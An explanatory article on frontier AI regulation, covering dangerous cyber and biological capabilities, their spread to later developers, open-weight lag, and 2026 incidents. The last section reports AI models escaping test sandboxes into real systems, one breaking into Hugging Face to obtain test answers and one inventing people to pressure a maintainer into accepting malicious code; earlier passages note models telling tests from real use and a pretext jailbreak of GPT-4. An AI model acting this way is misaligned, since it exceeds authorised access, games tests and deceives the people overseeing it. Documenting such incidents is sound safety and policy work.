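# Frontier AI regulation: finding dangerous capabilities before deployment and keeping later developers from repeating the same hazards

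## Frontier models, dangerous capabilities and the minefield comparison

Frontier AI regulation is the branch of AI policy that deals with frontier models and the companies that build them. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as drafting a contract, repairing a computer program and answering a chemistry question. Frontier regulation became central to AI policy in 2023, in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when prominent researchers warned that slightly more capable systems might help people carry out cyber, chemical or biological attacks.

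Much of the difficulty arises because several developers are working toward similar capabilities. One company may find that its new model can do something dangerous and respond well by adding safeguards, restricting access or withholding the model. The next company to build a model that strong may well create the same danger, whether or not it has checked for it.

### Why developers do not know in advance what a model can do

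*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey written with guidance from over 100 experts, describes how developers make such a model. In pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio through a network of simple connected units, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections when the network makes mistakes. The task for a language model is usually to predict the next word or piece of a word. In post-training, the developer refines the model, for example by rewarding answers that people prefer or program code that works. Finally, the developer connects the model to other software, such as a chat window or a search engine. A model can acquire the ability to break into a server through training without anyone programming it in, and the developer learns of it by trying the model out.

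Developers can forecast fairly well how a model's error on its training task will fall as computing power and data increase. That error falls smoothly, but particular skills don't follow such a curve. In a July 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, Markus Anderljung, then head of policy at the Centre for the Governance of AI, gave the example of multiplying three-digit numbers. Language models would do very badly at it, and then quite suddenly a stronger one would manage it. Researchers dispute how sudden such jumps are. Either way, developers can miss a skill, because nobody can test a general-purpose model on every task it might be good at.

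A model's capabilities can also grow or come to light after release. Once language models were in public use, users found that the models solve many more problems when told to reason step by step. Access to a calculator or a search engine also extends a model's abilities without any change to the model itself. Testing has become less reliable as models have improved. Bengio and colleagues report that by early 2026 models were more often distinguishing tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed until after release.

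### What counts as dangerous

A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could cause severe harm, such as carrying out a cyberattack. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tested Claude Mythos Preview, which the American company Anthropic had just announced. When testers gave the model network access and told it to attack, it carried out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginners' exercises.

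In biology, the fear is that a model could guide a novice through designing and making a biological weapon. This possibility can affect a release even if nobody has shown that the model can do it. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule it out.

Loss of control does not require a malicious user. In an April 2026 risk report, Anthropic considers a model that works inside an organisation and, on its own initiative, tampers with the organisation's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of AI safety research.

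Regulators still have to decide which models a rule should cover. Toner and Fist, who ran workshops on the question in 2023 for two American think tanks, pointed out that "frontier" can mean the moving cutting edge of the technology or any model above a fixed level of risk. They thought the cutting edge was the more workable basis for regulation because uncertainty is greatest there. But a model that has fallen behind the cutting edge can still help someone build a weapon, and rules written only for the cutting edge would miss a company that reaches that level two years late. The amount of computing power used in training is an attractive criterion because regulators can measure it, but it has weaknesses too. Toner and Fist compared it with the American rule that banks must report transactions above $10,000, which led people to split large payments into small ones.

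### The three problems of 2023

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) shaped the debate. Its two dozen authors came from universities, think tanks and AI companies. They used "frontier model" in the risk-based sense, to mean a model that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety severely. They chose "could" because many of the precautions they proposed have to start before anyone knows whether a model has such capabilities. They then named three problems that, in their view, set these models apart from other software.

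They called one the unexpected capabilities problem, meaning that dangerous capabilities can arise without warning and escape detection, both during development and after release. Mythos Preview has become the standard recent example, though a disputed one. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote that the company had not explicitly trained the model for its hacking skills, and that these emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), a blog essay, suggests instead that targeted training produced most of the jump. Anthropic's account carries more weight because the company knows how it trained the model and the essay presents its view as a suspicion, but the company also has an interest in how the story sounds. If the sceptic is right, a developer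 who trains a model this way should expect its hacking skills to improve, but would still have to test it to learn by how much.

The deployment safety problem is that developers cannot reliably stop a released model from doing harm. They train models to refuse harmful requests, but users find wordings that get around the refusals. Whether a request is harmful often depends on context that the model cannot check. Anderljung told 80,000 Hours that a colleague got GPT-4 to write a deceptive email aimed at a particular politician by claiming to be a cybersecurity researcher studying such attacks, who could have made the same request legitimately.

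Capabilities also spread, which is the proliferation problem. Training a frontier model is expensive (hundreds of millions of dollars by 2026) but running one is cheap, so far more people can misuse such a model than can build it. Anderljung and colleagues listed open release, theft and independent reproduction as the routes, and gave examples of how long the spread took. Meta gave researchers access to its language model LLaMA in February 2023, and within a week people had posted it on public websites, against the terms of access. About seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, DeepMind had a stronger model. An outside group took two years to reproduce AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Anderljung and colleagues did not claim that these cases were typical, and some of the cases did no harm.

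Each problem makes the others worse. A developer who does not know of a capability cannot design safeguards against it, and by the time somebody discovers it, there may be copies of the model that nobody can take back. The authors' main conclusion from this was that regulation has to begin while the model is still in development, because rules for particular uses of AI, such as in hospitals or power stations, come too late.

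They proposed three building blocks for regulation. First, experts, industry and public bodies would develop safety standards, which could later become law. These would require developers to assess risks before release, let outside experts examine the model, base the release decision on the findings, and keep monitoring the model afterwards. Second, registration and reporting requirements and whistleblower protection would let regulators see what developers were building. Third, enforcement could range from voluntary certification to fines or a required licence to release a frontier model, and possibly to develop one.

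*Frontier AI Regulation* acknowledged several objections to its own proposals. Early rules might lock in a poor understanding of the technology, burden safety research, or entrench the leading companies. The paper considered licensing justified only for activities with evidence of possible large-scale harm. Some of its authors worked for Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, and a short summary with the same title, by Anderljung, Schuett and Trager, said it was healthy to be suspicious for that reason. Toner and Fist objected on more practical grounds that no existing proposal was ready to become law, and that without an agreed set of tests it was too soon to require particular ones. They would have started with reporting.

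### A race through a minefield

In *Racing through a minefield*, an essay published on his blog Cold Takes in December 2022, half a year before the white paper, Holden Karnofsky (2022) described the position of a company on the verge of building extraordinarily powerful AI. If it hurries, it may cause a global catastrophe, but if it holds back, a less careful company may get there first and cause one anyway. Karnofsky compared this to a race through a minefield in which every racer hopes to be ahead, but anyone who moves too quickly can set off a mine big enough to endanger them all. The comparison is useful because of the size of the mine. In ordinary competition, a careful firm may benefit when a reckless rival ruins itself. Here the rival's mistake could also harm the careful firm, which therefore has a direct stake in how carefully its rivals proceed.

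He listed six kinds of action for cautious companies and governments: technical work to keep AI systems from forming dangerous aims, measuring and demonstrating the danger, avoiding races, sharing information selectively, monitoring for dangerous projects worldwide, and deploying safe systems promptly to help defend against unsafe ones. He described the technical work as "charting a safe path through the minefield". In a footnote, he thanked a reader for suggesting that image to replace his earlier one, "removing mines from the minefield".

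A racer who finds a safe path through a minefield does not remove the mines, so a follower who doesn't know the path can still step on one. Similarly, a company that makes its own model safe does not change the next company's. Karnofsky wrote that even if a safe system took only about ten per cent more effort than a dangerous one, the situation would still be nerve-wracking, because so many developers might skip the extra work.

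He was concerned about misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue aims their makers never intended, and specifically about systems able to automate scientific and technical progress. The minefield comparison also applies to misuse. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Anderljung used his own version, in which the mines were biological weapons and offensive hacking. He wanted the leading developers to spot each mine and plant a flag beside it for those who follow, meaning a rule against developing that kind of model. He did not expect flags to be enough, because some developers would work in secret and computing power would get cheaper. Society would therefore also have to disarm mines by building up its defences until it could live with the capability.

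Some dangerous capabilities become less dangerous as newer models appear, like mines that weaken with age. If the best current models are defending a network, a model two generations older may be a poor attacker. But Anderljung thought the danger from biological weapons depends on whether someone can make one, and that a better model elsewhere does little to reduce it.

The minefield comparison also applies to accidents in testing. Testing whether a model can steal a chief executive's password could harm a real company, so Anderljung suggested leaving out the last step, for instance by attaching a harmless file to the deceptive email. Every developer who repeats the experiment has to take the same care.

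Anthropic both took a safe path and removed some mines in its handling of Mythos Preview in 2026. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model could turn software flaws into complete attacks. This was one of the company's main reasons for withholding a general release and offering the model through Project Glasswing, a programme that uses it to help secure critical software. Withholding the model leaves the mines in place for later developers, while repairing a flaw removes one for everyone, since no later model can exploit that flaw in the repaired software. By June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), sceptics of the alarm over Mythos Preview were pointing out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 equalled it on a range of cyber tests, which also suggests that a second developer already faced the same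 hazards.

### Two meanings of "downstream"

Calling the racers who follow the leader "downstream" is ambiguous, because the word can mean further along the supply chain or later in time. Anderljung and colleagues use the first meaning when they write of downstream users and applications, which receive a model from its developer and build on it. A rival that trains its own model from scratch a year later is downstream only in the second sense, because it has taken nothing from the first developer.

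A later developer is any developer who reaches a given dangerous capability after the first one, by whatever route. A downstream modifier is a later developer who starts from someone else's model and changes it, for example by training it further. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, lets a developer borrow from a model without possessing it. In March 2023 a Stanford group used both modification and distillation when it spent less than $600 to train Meta's LLaMA further on answers from an OpenAI model, in an attempt to recreate ChatGPT. Later research suggests that models trained this way fall short of the stronger model's abilities.

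A supplier can attach a warning to its model, so a developer who modifies the model also receives the warning. This is one reason modifiers' duties need separate treatment. A rival building a model from scratch has no supplier to warn it. Anderljung and colleagues propose that developers report to regulators, while Toner and Fist listed programmes for sharing incidents across the industry only as something worth investigating.

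The minefield comparison raises three questions for regulation. Who looks for dangerous capabilities before a model is deployed? Does the finder tell its customers, a regulator, or competing developers? What must those who are warned then do?

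## Why later developers meet the same hazards

The cost of reaching a fixed level of capability keeps falling, so companies that could not afford to build a model with a given dangerous capability last year can afford it this year. Each of them has to find and handle the danger for itself, so it is not enough for one company to be careful.

### The falling cost of a fixed capability

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe this process with a mathematical model. A developer spends *i* dollars on computing power for training. The available hardware determines how many operations the money buys, b = f_h(i), and the training algorithm determines what performance those operations yield, p = f_a(b). Performance here means something directly measurable, such as a language model's error in predicting the next word. Together these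 give p = f_a(f_h(i)). Because chips become cheaper and algorithms more efficient, the same *i* yields a higher *p* each year.

Reaching a fixed *p* therefore costs less each year, so more developers can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A developer that keeps spending the same amount gets a higher *p*, which they call the performance effect. Because both effects come from the same improvements, the leader has usually moved ahead by the time a follower reaches last year's frontier.

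They illustrate this with a "Capability X" that appears once a model's performance passes a certain level. At first, nobody can afford to train a model that has it. After one round of efficiency gains the largest investor can, after a second a mid-sized company can, and after a third an individual can. They infer that large investors will generally meet new dangers first and that everyone else will meet them later, roughly in order of budget.

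If the cost of a given capability falls threefold a year, one that costs $100 million today will cost about $11 million in two years and $1.2 million in four. The paper's historical cases are close to that rate. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image dataset, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of about 3.8-fold a year. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price, a fall of 3.2-fold a year.

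The rate can also be estimated from its two parts. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled about every two years, and the operations needed for a given accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months. Together, these trends cut costs about 3.6-fold a year, so the $100 million capability would cost $8 million after two years and roughly $620,000 after four. The data end in 2022 and come mostly from image recognition, so the rate for a language model in 2026 could be quite different.

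The basic model also assumes that every developer spends a constant amount, gets each efficiency gain immediately and can use only the models it has trained itself. Pilz and colleagues relax all three assumptions. The largest companies have raised their spending much faster than others, which lengthens their lead. They also keep their best algorithms secret, so other companies get them through leaks, staff who change jobs and independent rediscovery. But followers catch up completely on tasks where performance has a ceiling. For example, a program that reads handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy has little left to gain.

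The richest developers usually reach a hazard first, but biology may be an exception. AlphaFold, the protein-structure system, needed about a thousandth of the computing power that went into GPT-3. A small laboratory with a specialised model might therefore be the first to reach a biological hazard, with no large company ahead of it to warn others.

### Four routes to the same capability

A later developer can train its own model, distil a stronger one, alter an open-weight model or steal one. The route it takes affects how many of the first developer's precautions carry over. Some precautions are in the model itself, mainly its training to refuse harmful requests. Others are outside the model, such as filters, monitoring and the ability to close accounts. The first developer also knows what it tested, what the model managed to do and what surprised the testers.

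A developer that trains its own model gets only the parts of this that the first developer has published. The Chinese company Z.ai announced its model GLM-5.3 in August 2026, four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), states that as the company scaled up post-training, cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". Z.ai had used the same base model for the previous version. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai therefore misjudged how quickly the skill would develop, even though it was aiming for that skill and had Mythos Preview as a well-known precedent.

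A distilled model may pick up some of the stronger model's refusals along with its abilities, but the filters, monitoring and test results stay with the first developer. The later developer may not know which abilities its model has picked up. How much distillation contributes to the strongest open-weight models is unclear. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security firm Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be a distillation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, did not respond to a request for comment. The Decoder has raised distillation as a possible reason why Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is so far behind American models at writing exploits, the programs that turn a software flaw into an attack. If that is right, distillation only partly passes on dangerous skills.

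A downstream modifier who starts from an open-weight model gets its full capability immediately. The model comes with its refusal training, but anyone who holds the weights can often undo that training easily, as AISI points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Monitoring, filters and bans depend on control over access, which the first developer permanently gives up on release. Later developers can learn what the first developer found more easily on this route than on the others, because the findings can be published beside the download, though nobody has to read them. The download page for GLM-5.3 lists three further-trained variants, 37 compressed ones, and about 410,000 downloads of the original in a month. Most such changes are presumably harmless, but a modifier can train the model further on attacking networks and create a danger that the original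 tests never covered.

A thief also gets the full capability and can remove the refusal training just as easily. Pilz and colleagues name competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. A thief who wants the model for attacks has no use for the safeguards. The stolen file may also come without its documentation, and a victim that does not notice the theft cannot warn anyone.

### Many developers, many chances to fail

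Suppose *n* developers reach the same dangerous capability, and each independently misses the hazard with probability *p*. The chance that all of them catch it is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one misses it is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With 20 developers and a 5 per cent chance of each missing it, this comes to 64 per cent. If each developer cuts its own risk to 1 per cent, the chance of at least one miss falls to 18 per cent.

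Real developers vary in how careful they are. If each of nineteen developers has a 1 per cent chance of missing the hazard and a twentieth has a 50 per cent chance, the chance that at least one misses it is 59 per cent. Even if the nineteen never missed it, the chance would still be 50 per cent.

Developers' failures to detect a hazard are correlated because many developers use the same public tests, and a gap in a shared test affects everyone who relies on it. If twenty developers each had an independent 5 per cent chance of missing a hazard, the chance of at least one miss would be about 64 per cent, and the chance that all twenty missed it would be practically zero. Suppose instead that there is a 4 per cent chance that a common blind spot makes all twenty miss the hazard, and that otherwise each independently misses it about 1 per cent of the time. Each developer's own risk is still about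 5 per cent, but the chance of at least one miss falls to about 22 per cent, while the chance that all twenty miss it rises to 4 per cent.

When developers' failures have shared causes, the formula overestimates the chance that at least one developer misses a hazard and greatly underestimates the chance that they all do. The first chance matters more when one public release is enough to do most of the harm, and the second when society's defence depends on somebody noticing the hazard in time to warn others. A well-founded warning that everyone reads is also a shared cause, but a helpful one, because it lowers *p* for every developer at once.

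The formula treats a miss as an oversight, but a developer may also know what its model can do and release it because it thinks the benefits outweigh the harms. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg analysed decisions of this kind as the unilateralist's curse. Several well-meaning people can each take an action alone, and each has an imperfect estimate of how much good or harm it would do. The action goes ahead if even one of them judges it worthwhile, so the outcome depends on the most favourable estimate.

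Even when every developer judges reasonably well, the chance that at least one wrongly thinks a release beneficial rises steeply with the number of developers. Suppose that releasing a model would do 1 unit of harm, and that each developer's estimate of that harm has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A single developer will wrongly think the release beneficial about 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one developer will do so is about 58 per cent among five developers and 97 per cent among twenty.

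This analysis closely fits open release, because it takes only one developer to release a model and nobody can take it back. A company that offers a model only through its own servers can correct a mistake by withdrawing it. The analysis also assumes good intentions, which is generous in a commercial race. The LessWrong post *I suspect OpenAI and Google would have been responsible* says those two companies would probably have handled the skills of Mythos Preview responsibly, but that none of the leading open-model developers takes safety nearly as seriously as the frontier companies do. That is one writer's impression, but it would take only one such developer to release a hazardous model.

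### How far behind the followers are

Leading American companies catch up with one another within weeks, while open-weight developers take months. Several organisations have tried to measure this longer lag, usually by finding the older closed model (one available only through its developer) that a new open-weight model matches, and counting the months between the two releases.

In July 2026, AISI compared the cyber skills of open and closed models. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, from ones a technically minded novice could do to ones that need an expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June, did about as well as the best closed models of February. AISI also tested the models on a cyber range, a simulated company network, called The Last Ones. It has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert about 20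 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on it as a model from the previous November. AISI trusts the range results less because it has few ranges. It also made no special effort to elicit the models' best performance, so the open models may be somewhat stronger than it found.

The American government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), likewise matched GLM-5.2's cyber skills to a model from February, and its overall abilities to one from December 2025. CAISI (2026) estimated that another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, lagged by about eight months overall. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, has estimates for cyber skills and for general ability, the latter based on an index that combines many tests.

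| Tester and date | Skills | Open-weight models | Lag behind the closed frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025 | Cyber | Releases from January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | Average of the best | About 3 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average of the best since January 2026 | 4 months |
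| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General and cyber | GLM-5.2 | 6 months general, 4 months cyber |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

Much of the spread comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare for public tests, knowingly or not, so the private figure is probably more accurate for new tasks. If so, the short lags in the table are slightly too short. Even so, all of these estimates are under a year.

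An average lag can also hide a sudden advance by the leading models. AISI warned that its figure for the lag did not predict when open models would match the large advances of April 2026.

### From Mythos Preview to Zero Energy

Those advances began with Mythos Preview. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangers, told Axios on 7 April that the model could find "tens of thousands of vulnerabilities" (*Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, 2026). Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous public release, had found about 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source software. When AISI tested Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, the model became the first to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

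Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only through Project Glasswing. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among the partners, along with more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic committed $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to groups that maintain open-source software. The partners were to repair their code before Mythos Preview or a similar model became widely available, so the programme assumed that other developers would build such models.

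Axios reported on the same day that OpenAI was finishing a similar model, also for a small set of companies. Before the end of April, AISI had found a second model at about the same level, OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that it too completed The Last Ones. AISI saw skill at cyber attacks as increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. If that is right, any company that builds better programming agents is heading for the same hazard, even if it has no interest in hacking.

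In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all of AISI's simulated attacks, in a comparison that also included OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that AISI had twice had to revise its estimate of how fast cyber capabilities were growing. In November 2025 it estimated that they doubled every eight months, and by February 2026 every 4.7 months, but the new models exceeded even the faster rate.

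Open-weight models came next. In June, the security writer Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that there was little point in still debating access to Mythos Preview. If he meant that open models had caught up, that was premature, since GLM-5.2 was then at about the level of February's closed models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came closer in July. British and American testers report that it completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). By then, four publicly released closed models had also completed it, the best of them in six or seven of ten attempts.

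Whether an open-weight model has matched Mythos Preview depends on which skill is compared. Epoch AI points out that finding a flaw and building an attack that exploits it are separate abilities. Open models have done well at finding flaws. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes two studies in which small open models reproduced most of the analyses Anthropic had showcased, although explaining a flaw that somebody has already found is easier than finding it unaided. On CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent in August, slightly above the best closed models in Z.ai's comparison.

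Open models are weaker at building attacks. In the joint British and American tests, Kimi K3 did not manage to run code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, in any of 41 tasks. The best closed models did so in 20 on average. GLM-5.3 narrowed the gap. Z.ai's model card gives it 54.4 on ExploitBench, a test of exploit writing, against 78.0 for Anthropic's Fable 5 and 76.5 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Counting back Epoch AI's lag of six to seven months from GLM-5.3's announcement also puts it level with the best closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview. So an open-weight model repeated Mythos Preview's best-known feat within four months, though less reliably, but by October none had matched its full range of abilities.

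On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) presented results from a much harder cyber range than The Last Ones. Zero Energy has stronger defences and lacks the deliberate attack path built into The Last Ones. Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports that experts spent five months designing, building and securing it. The models had to take over the research department's Windows systems, starting without any login details. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all 11 completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra on all 12, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The models worked out new techniques themselves, testing hypotheses and building their own tools. The median successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

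The range was easier to attack than a well-run company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal services sooner than the designers intended. The network was also small and had no cloud services, unlike most organisations' networks. The result therefore doesn't prove that the models can break into any company. But these conditions explain less of the progress since the summer, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the range every time.

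Fakti reports that AISI expects open-weight models may have comparable skills in 2027. This is consistent with the lags measured so far of four to seven months, which, counted from December, would end between April and July.

### Do later developers have an easier time?

A later developer has advantages that the first one lacked. It knows which capability to look for, and it can use tests that others have built. Companies may also have repaired the flaws that the first model found. If these advantages are large enough, *p* in the formula falls with each new developer, and the twentieth is much less worrying than the second.

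The best case for this view is Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that Moonshot announced in October 2026 after removing cyber-related data from its training. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the model scored 81.0 per cent on the company's internal cyber test, against 90.5 for a similar version without the precautions. This kind of safeguard is well suited to open release because someone modifying the model can strip out refusals, but must train it further to add a skill it never learned.

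The reduction was modest, though, and the filtered model still did better on the test than its predecessor. Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", so its caution depends on what others have already built. Each time a closed model moves the frontier, this standard permits a stronger open model without the monitoring that the closed one has.

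Z.ai also acted on what it found, delaying the release of GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks and giving selected security partners early access. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then published the weights under a licence that lets anyone use them. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model after that. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require organisations to register before using the models most capable of cyberattacks. Two weeks may be long enough to test a model, but it gives everyone else little time to prepare for its release.

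Public warnings also had little visible effect on some models released after Mythos Preview. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits, and the joint assessment found the same of Kimi K3. Both models were released after the hacking skills of frontier models had been front-page news for two or three months. Knowing about a hazard is evidently not enough to make a developer guard against it, particularly when customers want the same skill for defence.

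That demand is legitimate. Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after the guardrails on American models had blocked its requests. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* contrasts this with the reply of Papadatos, a critic of such releases, that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* is sceptical of the alarm for a different reason, arguing that open models keep pace with closed ones on well-known benchmarks but cannot yet match them at varied, independent work. It concedes that an open model at the level of Mythos Preview is a harder case than earlier scares.

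The value of a head start therefore depends on whether anyone can use it to remove the danger. Software owners can do so by repairing flaws, but Pilz and colleagues warn that in biology, even a very capable model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker model designed.

Even in software, a repair can help attackers until users receive it. The makers of the Firefox browser publish the code of their security fixes before the update reaches users. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

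## The test-environment breaches of 2026

Developers can repeat one another's testing accidents as well as build similarly dangerous models. In the first seven months of 2026, models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI broke into real organisations' computer systems during tests of the models' hacking skills. Several break-ins went unnoticed for months, and most came to light in quick succession after OpenAI published an account of its own.

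The tests had similar designs. A tester gives a model a simulated network and tells it to break in, often as a capture-the-flag exercise, where the goal is to find a hidden piece of information. Developers normally add filters that block hacking, but the tester switches them off because they would hide how much the model can do. Outsiders' safety then depends on the test's isolation, which should let the model reach only the simulated targets.

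### What happened, and who knew

The earliest known case dates from January 2026, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a real target. Anthropic did not discover this until August.

Three more incidents followed from April onwards, involving Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that they happened during tests Anthropic ran with Irregular, a company that several developers hire to evaluate their models. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. In the most serious incident, Opus 4.7 got into a company's database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another, malicious software that Mythos 5 published ran on 15 outside systems.

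Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, also during a test conducted by Irregular. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that in each case the model stopped once it recognised that the company was real.

An accident at OpenAI exposed the others. According to OpenAI's 21 July disclosure (OpenAI, 2026), its models used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. A later technical report from OpenAI dates the main break-in to 11–13 July.

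Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, attributes the attack to an autonomous AI system but does not identify the model. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, an alert led OpenAI's staff to suspicious activity in one of their own evaluations. When they compared evidence with Hugging Face on 20 July, they realised that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident.

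UK AISI's accident came after OpenAI's disclosure. AISI's *Incident Report* describes what happened between 25 and 28 July, during a comparison of seven models on two cyber ranges. AISI had given the models internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. In 10 of 122 attempts, a model took action on the live internet that AISI had not authorized. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented people to put pressure on the maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

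Meta confirmed an incident on 5 August, after the news site The Information reported it, according to Fortune (2026). In a statement carried by The News, Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular and said the model had exploited a security flaw in an outside service. A letter from Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) to Meta's chief executive identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1.

The Moonshot case is less serious. On 6 August an American research firm, Frontier Security, rather than Moonshot itself, announced that Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment developed by AISI, according to The Standard. OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) attributes the escape to a configuration flaw and records no direct harm. The American models, by contrast, also hacked outside institutions (Insurance Journal, 2026).

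| Incident | When it happened | When the developer or tester knew | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early Opus 4.6 | January | August | September |
| Anthropic, three further incidents | From April | 24 July | 30 July |
| Google, Gemini | May | Late July | 18 September |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face break-in | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| AISI, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 25–28 July | 28 July | 4 August |
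| OpenAI, test run by Irregular | Not stated | 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta, Muse Spark 1.1 | Not stated | Late July, by Irregular's account | 5 August |

### How one notice led to the next

A hazard notice is a message from one developer telling others, or an authority, about a dangerous capability or an accident. OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July served as one. Anthropic says that it began reviewing its own records in response on 23 July. It stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day, and by the next day it had found three incidents in six of 141,006 runs. Its records of these incidents were up to three months old.

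The incidents had been easy to miss. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts. The incidents occurred in six of 141,006 runs, so a random check of 1 per cent of the runs would have had only about a 6 per cent chance of including any of the six. When Anthropic published its findings, it had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

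Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI that an OpenAI model had exploited a real website during a similar test, as OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August. OpenAI learned of its second accident eight days after announcing its first, probably because of the search that the announcement had prompted. An Irregular spokesperson told Sabin that Irregular had notified all the relevant developers by late July.

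Because several developers used Irregular, the accidents were more widespread but the warning was faster. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) notes that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all used the company, and Google was later found to have had the same problem. A single fault could affect several developers who each thought their test was isolated, but once Irregular knew of the fault, it knew which developers to warn. Responsibility for checking the connection seems to have been unclear. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, and Anthropic likewise describes a misunderstanding with Irregular.

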